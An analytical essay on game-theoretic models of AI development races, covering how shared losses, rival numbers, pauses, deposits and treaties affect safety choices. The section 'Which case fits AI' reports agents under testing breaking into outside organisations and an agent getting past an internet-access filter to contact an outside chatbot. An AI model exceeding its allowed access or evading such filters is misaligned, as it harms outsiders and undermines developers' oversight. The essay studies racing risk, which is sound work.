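In practice, a careless developer may suffer setbacks before the race is over, but in the model carelessness has no consequences until then. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures move faster, but the more often they ignore them, the more likely they are to suffer a setback themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), careless teams earn money from intermediate products, but customers may find out about the carelessness and refuse to use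 those products.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that the rewards of moving first can push firms to deploy too early. They also show that firms may instead wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiment.

These restraints work only if a team's faults are discovered in time. A company whose chatbot insults customers will lose them within days. But the model describes faults that appear only once the system is powerful or widely used, and these will not slow the team down before it has won. As Tan argued, waiting also does not protect a firm from a rival's disaster. The objection is therefore strong against applying the model to ordinary product defects, but weak against applying it to rare, late and very large failures. Where some shortcuts are discovered early, they are worth less to the team that takes them, and the race should be safer than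 the formulas predict.

### Whether caution sells

Customers may also value a product more if it is safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), describe the standard view in law and economics that market forces give companies a reason to make their products safe, and that liability law and regulation add incentives where these are too weak.

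*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can even raise spending on safety. The paper models several firms that build products on one supplier's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms generally spend more on preventing such errors than would maximise their joint profits, because each wants to take business from the others. But the supplier may spend too little, because the firms keep part of the benefit.

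To add this to the case where nobody knows any capability, suppose that full safety would earn each of two teams an extra tenth of the prize from customers, win or lose, and that partial safety would earn a proportionate share. With μ = 1 and e = 1, cutting safety by ε now lowers a team's expected payoff by 0.5ε through added danger and by 0.1ε through lost sales. The teams choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 40%.

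But customers pay for safety they can see. Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, yet the leading companies neglect the research needed to understand and prevent unlikely catastrophes. A company could therefore have an excellent safety record with its customers while taking a great deal of the risk that the model describes.

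## Whether the winner alone or every contestant creates the danger

The formulas above include only the winner's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues defend this in a footnote, arguing that a careless team that builds a disastrous AI before its rivals finish has by definition won the race. This is right if a project becomes dangerous only once it is complete, but if an unfinished project can cause a disaster, a team could cause one without winning.

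Which contestants create the danger depends on the technology. A faulty product hurts nobody until someone sells it, so only the winner's faults matter (winner-only risk). But if several laboratories are racing to make a vaccine from a live virus, the virus can escape from any of them. In some models, including Fudenberg and Koh's in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most advanced project creates danger, so a follower adds none until it takes the lead. Sometimes carelessness harms only the careless contestant.

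### The same precautions, a lower chance of survival

Armstrong and colleagues analyse only the case in which the winner alone creates the danger, but it is easy to change their model so that every project is dangerous. Suppose each of the n teams can cause a disaster, independently of the others, and everyone escapes only if all n projects are safe. As in their simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

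With e = 1, a team gets something only if it wins and no disaster occurs. If only the winner creates risk, a team's expected payoff is ps, where p is its chance of winning and s is its safety level. If every project is dangerous, that payoff is multiplied by the safety levels of all its rivals. This factor is positive and the team can't change it, so it doesn't affect which s is best. Each team therefore chooses s = μ/n in both cases, but the chance of avoiding disaster is s under winner-only risk and sⁿ when every project is dangerous.

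With μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. They avoid disaster 50% of the time if only the winner is dangerous, and 25% of the time if both are. Five teams each choose 0.2, and they avoid disaster 20% of the time if only the winner is dangerous, but only 0.03% of the time if all five are.

When e = 1, the teams don't respond to the extra danger because its two effects cancel exactly. A dangerous rival makes the prize less likely to survive, which gives a team less reason to hurry, but also less reason to be careful, because there is less left to protect.

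Whether the projects fail independently also matters. If all the teams relied on the same flawed technique, their projects would tend to fail together, and for given safety levels the chance of avoiding disaster would lie somewhere between sⁿ and s.

### When losing is better than a disaster

If e is below 1, a team that loses to a safe rival still gets 1 − e. If only the winner's project can cause a disaster, the losing team's own carelessness can't endanger this payoff. But if every project is dangerous, a team's carelessness can destroy this payoff as well as the prize for winning, so it has more reason to be careful.

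Leaving out the rivals' safety levels, which again only multiply everything, the team's payoff is s(1 − e + ep). As before, a cut of ε gains (ε/μ) × se from the better chance of winning. But it now costs ε(1 − e + e/n) instead of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ(1/e − 1 + 1/n), capped at 1,

compared with μ/(en) under winner-only risk.

| Two teams, μ = 1 | Safety level, winner-only | Chance of no disaster | Safety level, every project dangerous | Chance of no disaster |
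|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| e = 0.8 | 0.63 | 63% | 0.75 | 56% |
| e = 0.7 | 0.71 | 71% | 0.93 | 86% |
| e = 0.6 | 0.83 | 83% | 1 | 100% |

So a race with more sources of danger can be the safer one. For two teams with μ = 1, this happens when enmity is between 0.5 and about 0.76. (At 0.5 or below, both kinds of race are perfectly safe.)

The formula only guarantees that a team can't gain from a small change. A team could also make its project completely safe, give up most of its chance of winning and hope for the consolation. With two teams and μ = 1, this never raises its payoff. At e = 0.8, for example, a safety level of 0.75 gives a payoff of 0.45 and full safety gives 0.425, both before multiplying by the rival's safety level.

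With five teams, a team can gain by switching to full safety. At e = 0.8 and μ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.45 and a payoff of 0.162. A team that switched to full safety would win less than 1% of the time, but its payoff would rise to 0.203, so the formula's answer is not an equilibrium. Full safety for everyone isn't one either, because each team would then gain by lowering its safety slightly.

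The only equilibrium in which all five teams choose the same fixed level of precaution is one where they take none. A team that is certain its rivals will destroy everything gains nothing from being careful. This equilibrium is fragile, because any chance that all the rivals' projects were safe would give the team a reason to take some care. In any other equilibrium, the teams choose different levels or choose at random.

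### Danger from having a technology and danger from advancing it

We can't tell from a single probability of disaster when the danger arises, which matters for deciding whether a pause would help. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses hazard rates to study this for civilisation as a whole. It adds up the hazard rate over time to get a cumulative hazard, H. The chance of survival is then e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the symbol for enmity. If two projects each have a cumulative hazard of 0.69, each has a 50% chance of being safe. Together their hazard is 1.39 and the chance of survival is 25%, as in the race between two dangerous projects above.

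Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it further. A laboratory that stores a dangerous virus runs a state risk, because the virus could leak on any day it is stored. An experiment that might make the virus more contagious adds a transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) traces the distinction to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called transition risk "step risk".

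A pause in development stops the transition risk but not the state risk. If the hazard comes entirely from the current state of technology, and nothing else changes, a permanent pause makes eventual disaster certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might have been lower then, but the world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

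If the hazard comes entirely from new development, stopping for good is the safest choice. Slowing down is not always safer, because a slower project still takes the same steps eventually. In one model, the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is one, halving the speed halves the hazard rate but doubles the time, so the total danger stays the same. If the power is two, the hazard rate falls to a quarter and the total danger halves. If the power is a half, halving the speed raises the total danger by about 41%. The power is probably above one in a race where haste leaves no time to check results.

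Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress often makes long-term survival more likely, because it shortens the time spent in dangerous states and makes societies rich enough to spend more on safety. The revised version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

The paper's result is a weak argument against pausing a single dangerous technology, because it concerns all technology advancing together, including the vaccines and detection systems that protect people. In one of the paper's examples, protection improves on a fixed schedule and only the dangerous technology speeds up, which makes disaster certain where survival had been possible. The paper also states that its result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

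The effect of a pause in a race depends heavily on what happens to safety research during it. Gan includes both kinds of danger and assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing while capability stands still. In his baseline, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at any given level of capability to 36% of what it was.

If two laboratories paused for a year while their existing systems carried a combined state risk of 2% a month, the chance of disaster during that year would be about 21% without safety research and about 14% with safety research at Gan's rate. With the research, development would resume at about a third of the earlier hazard. Because the pause is itself dangerous, it is worthwhile only if it reduces later danger by more than the danger it adds. Gan's rate is an assumption chosen to fit a scenario, not a measurement, and a lower rate could change whether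 the pause is worthwhile.

### When only the careless side suffers

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts model private setbacks in *To regulate or not*. Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps, and the first to finish takes the prize. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer spends nothing on them and moves at a higher speed, v. A developer that is unsafe throughout the race has a chance q of a setback that wipes out all its gains, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that chance.

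The developers in this model tend to copy others in their population who are doing better, whereas those in the other models work out their best reply. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

Suppose the prize is close enough that earnings along the way hardly matter, and that its value divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs to reach it is 10. An unsafe developer moves v = 1.5 times as fast, but if it wins, it loses the prize with probability q = 0.6. Two safe developers finish together and get 5 each per round. If only one is unsafe, it gets an average of 10 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 6 per round and the safe one gets nothing. If both are unsafe, they split that amount and get 3 each. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, even though both would get more if both were safe.

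In general, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if q is above 1 − 1/v. Safe conduct tends to spread only if q is above 1 − 1/(3v), where it earns more than unsafe conduct against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe. With v = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

| Chance of a setback, q (v = 1.5, prize close) | Conduct that spreads | Conduct that earns developers more if all adopt it |
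|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer does best to be safe if it is sure its rival will be safe too. Unsafe conduct still spreads, because a safe developer gets nothing if its rival is unsafe. Assuring each developer that its rival will be safe might therefore be enough to prevent unsafe conduct in this range. Below 0.67, a developer would be unsafe even if it were certain its rival would be safe.

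Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in the middle region, and warn that it would lower welfare when q is below 0.33. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out any harm to the public. If the prize is distant, earnings along the way matter most and safe conduct spreads more easily. Developers then act more safely than would maximise their earnings, which is the reverse of the problem in the middle region.

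These results assume that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* simulates networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe conduct is less common in these networks under almost all the conditions simulated. Arranging the developers on a regular grid instead makes little difference.

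### When the setback falls on everyone

In a supplement, Han and colleagues model a case where an unsafe developer's setback also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. If the prize is close, neither threshold changes, because a safe developer already earns almost nothing against an unsafe rival and so has almost nothing more to lose. If the prize is distant, unsafe conduct spreads under a wider range of conditions, because being safe no longer protects a developer's earnings.

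The claim that sharing the setback makes no difference when the prize is close questionably assumes that two unsafe developers who meet face only one chance of disaster between them, so each keeps its earnings with probability 1 − q. If either project could independently ruin both, that probability would be (1 − q)². With v = 1.5, two safe developers would then do better than two unsafe ones once q passed 0.18 rather than 0.33, and safe conduct would spread once q passed 0.71 rather than 0.78.

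For example, at q = 0.25, two unsafe developers would each get 5.6 per round if a setback affected only the developer that had it, which is more than the 5 they would each get if both were safe. If either developer's setback could ruin both, they would each get 4.2. Both would then be worse off than if they had been safe, but each would still have a reason to be unsafe.

Even then, the worst outcome for a developer in this model is to end up with nothing. It would have more reason to be careful if a disaster could leave it worse off than if it had never raced.

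### Which case fits AI

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, harmed outsiders during testing. AI systems can therefore cause harm before their developers release them, which does not fit the assumption that only the winner creates the danger.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

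Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run, and the company also paused other work on its most capable models.

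These harms occurred during development, and none was a catastrophe. They are good evidence that an AI project can reach outside its developer's systems before it has won anything. But we can infer little from them about how likely such a project is to cause a disaster, because a break-in that people can detect and repair may have little in common with a failure that they can't.

The private-setback model fits these incidents badly, because outsiders were harmed too. It is harder to tell whether every project creates the danger or only the most advanced one. OpenAI and Anthropic are both among the leading developers, and two systems of similar ability can probably do similar damage, whichever is slightly ahead. A project with much weaker systems probably adds little danger. When applying the formula sⁿ to AI, it therefore seems best for n to count only the projects near the front, not every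 company in the race. Releasing a system could still add danger of its own, since many more people can then use it.

Most of the harms in these incidents happened while developers were testing a system's hacking ability to learn how dangerous it was before releasing it. A month of testing can therefore reduce the danger from release while adding to the danger during development, unless the developer runs the tests carefully.

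## How large the shared loss must be before competitors choose safety

Combining the formulas above shows how bad a disaster would have to be for the competitors themselves before they took every precaution.

### Prize, rivals and severity in one formula

When no team knows any team's capability and only the winner creates the danger, Armstrong and colleagues find a safety level of s = μ/(en). Enmity is e = (W − L)/(W + D), so

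s = μ(W + D)/(n(W − L)), capped at 1.

A larger shared loss, D, raises safety, as does a larger μ, which makes cutting corners less effective. Increasing the number of teams, n, lowers safety. If losers get nothing, the formula becomes (μ/n)(1 + D/W), so the loss and the prize, W, affect safety only through their ratio. A bigger prize then lowers safety, but never below μ/n.

Teams take every precaution once

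D ≥ n(W − L)/μ − W.

With W = 10, L = 0 and μ = 1, this threshold is 10 for two teams, 20 for three and 40 for five.

| Shared loss, D | Risk, two teams | Risk, three teams | Risk, five teams | Expected shared loss per team, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 70% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0% | 33% | 60% | 3.33 |
| 15 | 0% | 17% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0 |
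| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With three teams, the expected loss rises at first as D grows, because the disaster gets worse faster than the teams get more careful. It peaks at 3.33 when D = 10, halfway to the threshold, and falls to zero at D = 20. Insuring the teams against half of a loss of 20 would therefore lead them to cut corners and leave them worse off.

The threshold also depends heavily on the loser's payoff, L. For three teams, it would fall from 20 to 5 if losers got 5 instead of nothing, and rise to 50 if the winner would dominate the losers, so that L = −10. If defeat were exactly as bad as the disaster, enmity would be 1 however large D was, and three teams would never choose a safety level above a third.

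The threshold also depends on how much the teams know about capabilities. At D = 90, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 39% chance of disaster. No increase in D can bring that chance below 33%, because weak teams always have little reason to take care and stronger teams respond by cutting corners too. If all capabilities are public, the risk is about 10% at D = 90 and keeps falling towards zero as D grows.

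In the earlier illustration, where contestants choose both effort and risk, they stop cutting corners once

D ≥ W((n − 1)k/n − 1).

With W = 10 and k = 6, the threshold is 20 for two contestants, 30 for three and 38 for five, and it never passes 50. It levels off because a contestant with many rivals has only a small share of the total speed, so cutting corners adds little to its chance of winning. In the other model, a small cut in safety gives a team the same chance of overtaking its best rival however many rivals there are. But as rivals are added, the team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Nobody has measured μ or k for a real race, so the thresholds are useful for comparing cases but not for estimating how bad a real disaster would have to be.

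### Race or hold back

Suppose instead that each of two contestants can only race or hold back. If both hold back, nobody builds the technology and each gets 0. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. With W = 10, L = 0 and a 10% risk of disaster whenever anyone races, a contestant gets on average 9 − 0.1D if it races alone, −0.1D if it holds back while its rival races, and 4.5 − 0.1D if both race.

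| Shared loss and risk | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 20, risk 10% | 0 | 7 | −2 | 2.5 | Deadlock |
| D = 50, risk 10% | 0 | 4 | −5 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| D = 200, risk 10% | 0 | −11 | −20 | −15.5 | Stag hunt |
| D = 50, risk 10% alone, 30% if both race | 0 | 4 | −5 | −11.5 | Chicken |

At D = 20, both contestants would rather race each other than hold back together, so they have nothing to negotiate about. When D is between 45 and 90, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced.

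If the shared loss is above 90, racing alone has a negative payoff, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either could catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both contestants race and one in which both hold back. They both prefer the second, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

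At a fixed 10% risk, no value of D makes it worthwhile to hold back against a rival who is certain to race, because the contestant's expected loss is 0.1D either way. Tan argues that severity doesn't deter anyone once a race is under way. A large enough D can deter a contestant, however, if two racers are more dangerous than one, perhaps because a lone racer has time to test. If the risk is 10% with one racer and 30% with two, the game is chicken when D is between 17.5 and 90, meaning that each contestant wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Above 90, each does best to hold back whatever the other does.

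### When mutual restraint is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, model two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace. The first to develop the technology gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Each country prefers restraint, provided the other is restrained, when

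c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The right-hand side is the part of the first-mover advantage that a country could expect to gain by accelerating alone. With A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.2, it equals 3, so mutual restraint can be stable even when c is well below the full advantage of 10.

If c is read as an expected loss and acceleration adds a 10% risk of disaster, a shared loss of 30 is enough for competitors to choose safety. This is much lower than the 90 in the game above, largely because a restrained country here still develops the technology and has an even chance of coming first. If careful development really is safe, a treaty requiring it should therefore be easier to sustain than a treaty banning development.

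The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. In the stag hunt, both accelerating remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. Abraham and colleagues consider the conditions for a game of chicken unrealistic, but they assume that a second country's acceleration adds nothing to the shared cost. They acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game.

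They also model a race with many rounds. The technology might arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from partial progress. These interim earnings matter more if the technology is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose the threshold for c is 3 in the single-round game, and there is a 10% chance of arrival in each round. If a country that accelerates alone earns 0.1 less per round than it would if both held back, the threshold falls to 2.1. If it earns 0.1 more, the threshold rises to 3.9. AI companies earn money from each new model they release, so the second case seems closer to the current race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, suggests that counting risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

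In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, a winner that has raced carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses can still win. When there is little technological uncertainty and the loser gets nothing, their formulas imply that each of two equal states will pause if the other does, provided a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is at least 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if its rival races. Unequal states have different thresholds.

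One state may be far enough ahead to win 90% of the time when both behave alike. In that case, if the catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because it has little to lose. A disaster bad enough to restrain the leader may therefore not restrain the laggard.

### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, responds to the claim that the AI race is winner-takes-all and has "no pause button". It uses the game in the table. If nobody builds the technology, nothing happens. A lone builder wins, two builders have equal chances of winning, and only the winner's system affects the outcome. If its rival pauses, a contestant does best to pause too when the risk of disaster is above W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad the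 disaster is. This threshold is 10% if the disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The algebra is right, but the threshold depends heavily on how decision-makers compare disaster with victory. A leader who expects the technology to save him from dying of old age may think that winning is nearly as good as a disaster is bad, which would put the threshold near 50%. The essay also points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is. That is true when the question is whether a mutual pause is stable, but the cost of losing does affect how much a contestant must trust its rival before pausing.

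Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. The case for racing to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities) depends on the assumptions that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might go to war to stop it. A system able to defeat the strongest armies would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Losing control would be more likely because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, which leaves little time to develop safeguards. Whoever controlled the system could also dominate their own country, which would undermine the purpose of a race fought to protect democracy. Katzke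 and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

They add that a state needs less confidence in its rival as the gap in payoff between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so inspections need not be perfect. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will. (Their table gives these values only if the column player's payoff is read first.)

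This figure is too optimistic under their own assumptions. They treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, equal to extinction, so L = −D. In the game above, with a 10% risk, a contestant that gets nothing when it loses needs to be 29% confident at D = 200 and only 5% confident at D = 1,000. But if losing is as bad as the disaster, it needs to be at least 82% confident however large D becomes, because increasing D also makes losing worse. If racing led to disaster half the time, about 33% would be enough for very large D.

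The case for cooperation therefore depends more on how likely racing is to end in disaster than on how bad the disaster would be. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes a loss of control more likely, but they take no position on how likely it is. In their example, a state that sees a 10% risk in building superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, would build it. The state would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build it.

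Someone who wants to race for economic reasons, and doesn't believe in a decisive military advantage, can also reject the first assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes rivals more likely to race, an argument that applies to this person too. If rivals do respond this way, a state that starts a race should expect the payoff from both sides racing, not from racing alone.

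### When contestants disagree about the danger

Both Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues assume that the contestants agree about the danger, and leave disagreement for future work. Real estimates vary widely. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and median estimates of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These estimates answer different questions, so some of the spread isn't real disagreement. But with W = 10, a contestant who believed the 75% figure would join a mutual pause if D were above 3.3, while one who believed 5% would join only if D were above 190.

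Suppose D is 100 and one contestant believes the risk is 5% while the other believes it is 25%. The optimist expects 4.5 from racing alone, so it races whatever its rival does. The pessimist would prefer a mutual pause, but with the optimist racing, it expects −21.25 from racing too and −25 from holding back, so it also races. If the pessimist thought that two racers would be much more dangerous than one, it would hold back and the optimist would race alone. In both cases, racing goes ahead because of the optimist's low estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is wrong.

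An enforceable treaty could still help, because the optimist expects −0.25 if both race. But an optimist who put the risk at 1% would expect 3.95 if both raced, and would refuse even a perfectly enforced pause unless the other side compensated them.

The more contestants there are, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate the risk. Suppose the true risk is 10%, which at D = 100 is just high enough that each contestant should hold back if the others do. Each contestant independently estimates the risk as either 5% or 15%, with equal probability. The chance that at least one will race by mistake is then 75% with two contestants and 97% with five.

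Disagreement about severity has a similar effect when contestants can choose any level of safety. In the first model of this section, two teams with μ = 1 take every precaution if both believe that D = 10. If one of them believes that D = 0, and each knows what the other believes, the unworried team chooses a safety level of 0.68 and the worried one drops to 0.78 to stay competitive. The unworried team wins 60% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 28%, compared with 50% if neither team were worried. A team is more likely to win against a more careful rival, and so more likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

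Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, but it may be hard to get. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of expert papers. In it, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more transparent race could help rivals reach a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners. If he is right, speeding up the race to help rivals understand its risks would also increase those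 risks.

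## Whether a greater disaster stops a race already under way

The thresholds above apply to contestants who have not yet committed themselves. For a race already under way, two recent models have opposite results. In Tan's model, contestants deploy a dangerous technology at the same point however bad the disaster would be. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a great enough danger can keep two firms at a safe pace. The results differ because the models are based on different assumptions about the rival and the danger.

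### Why the disaster cancels out

Tan considers two sides developing the same technology, which is worth V. The race ends as soon as one of them deploys it, at a cost of I. Deployment is safe with probability π, and the side that waited then gets a share S of the value. If deployment is unsafe, both sides lose D. The payoffs are

deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

waiting while the rival deploys: SπV − (1 − π)D.

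The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other. What remains is (1 − 2S)πV − I. Deploying first is better than following when V is above

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π).

D doesn't appear in this threshold. It does appear in the value at which deployment becomes better than nobody deploying at all, which we find by setting the first payoff to zero:

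V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

If S = 0, π = 0.5, I = 1 and D = 10, these thresholds are 2 and 12. If the technology is worth 6, deploying first yields 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and waiting while the rival deploys yields −5. A side that expects its rival to deploy therefore does better by deploying first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

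Raising D to 20 moves V_S from 12 to 22 and leaves V_P at 2. Tan concludes that a greater danger enlarges the set of conditions under which rational actors deploy at a loss. This is correct, but both sides still deploy at the same values as before, and no sooner. The set grows because more of those deployments now result in a loss.

A more likely disaster does raise V_P, because it threatens the prize. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, V_P would rise from 2 to 4, and neither side would deploy a technology worth 3. But the deterrent effect is weak when the prize is large. At V = 6, π would have to fall below one sixth before either side held back.

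Two of Tan's printed results contain slips. Tan writes the size of the region as V_P − V_S and states that it grows with D, but the difference that grows is V_S − V_P. Tan's condition for the region to exist also includes V, although neither threshold depends on V. When S = 0, the printed inequality is really the condition for deployment at a given V to lose value. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives the correct condition from the same thresholds:

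D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

If the winner takes everything, any shared loss at all is enough. Neither slip changes Tan's main argument.

### Believing oneself the safer side

The cancellation is exact only if both sides are equally safe. With S = 0, the gain from deploying first instead of following is

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the extra reason to win that the more careful contestant had in the earlier illustration, and it grows with D. Suppose a side believes it has a 0.5 chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 0.45 chance. At D = 10, its threshold for deploying falls from 2 to 1. At D = 20, it falls to 0, so the side would deploy a worthless technology just to keep its rival from deploying first.

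Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. All three companies can believe they are the safest, though at most one can be right. A side that believed it was more dangerous than its rival would have a negative premium, and a greater disaster would make it hold back longer.

Tan also uses the model to argue that a "warning shot", a limited accident that shows people the danger, would not slow the race, because it would raise estimates of D, which has no effect on V_P. It could even speed up a side that believes it is safer than its rival. This view seems too pessimistic, because people also learn from an accident how often systems fail. If the accident lowered both sides' estimates of π equally, V_P would rise. If it mainly discredited the rival's methods, the premium would also rise, and the race could speed up as Tan predicts.

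### What happens if the rival is waiting

Tan's comparison assumes that somebody is about to deploy, whereas both countries in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues can still choose restraint. If a country expects its rival to wait, then at V = 6 it gets 0 by waiting too and −3 by deploying, so mutual waiting is as stable as mutual deployment.

D then matters again, because the larger it is, the less a side has to trust its rival for waiting to make sense. Suppose each side has an even chance of coming first if both deploy together. At D = 10, a side should wait if it is more than 25% confident that its rival will wait. At D = 20, it only has to be more than 11% confident.

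However, there is a good defense of Tan if the technology is becoming more valuable. Suppose both sides plan to wait until V reaches 12, where deployment breaks even. Each then has an even chance of getting 0 by coming first or −5 by coming second, for an average of −2.5. Deploying at V = 11 instead gives −0.5, so each would rather deploy early. Each can foresee this about the other, and so would rather deploy earlier still. This reasoning continues down to V = 2, where coming first and coming second both give −5.

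A greater D could prevent this by raising the break-even point above the most the technology could ever be worth. If that maximum were 15, both sides could expect to reach the break-even point of V = 12 when D = 10, but neither would ever reach V = 22 when D = 20. However, Tan also assumes that safety research raises π over time, which lowers the break-even point. At D = 20 and π = 0.9, it is only 3.3.

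Tan's conclusion therefore seems right if everyone expects the technology to be worth deploying one day and one side can deploy it before the other can react. It is much weaker if deployment may never be worthwhile, or if each side can see the other preparing.

Tan's discussion of inspections fits this. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from being able to deploy, the leader can safely wait until V_S. If they report that the rival is nearly ready, the leader may respond by rushing out an unsafe system.

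### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan compares the race with the choice of a planner who adds up both sides' payoffs. The planner counts the shared loss twice, and deploys only when V is above

V_social = (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

In the example this is 22, so a side that waited until its own break-even point of 12 would still deploy earlier than is best for the two sides together.

One of Tan's remedies is a deposit that the deploying side would forfeit. Only that side could lose it, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that a deposit of 2D, or 20 in the example, would raise V_P to the planner's threshold. This assumes the side loses the deposit only if the technology proves unsafe. But as Tan describes the scheme, the side forfeits the deposit if it deploys without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows. A certain loss deters more than a possible one, so a deposit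 of 2(1 − π)D, or 10, would then be enough.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit twice as large as the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still help. In Tan's formula, a deposit of 2 raises V_P from 2 to 4.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause. V_P reaches the planner's threshold when the share that goes to the side that waited is

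S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

This is 45% in the example, and 49.5% if D rises to 100. So the sides would have to divide the prize almost equally, and a worse disaster would require a more equal split. Kapelko objects that these remedies need an authority that can impose them. He proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange cooperation between laboratories and spend its fees on safety research, though he shows that the research could backfire if it also made the technology more capable.

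### Keeping pace with safety

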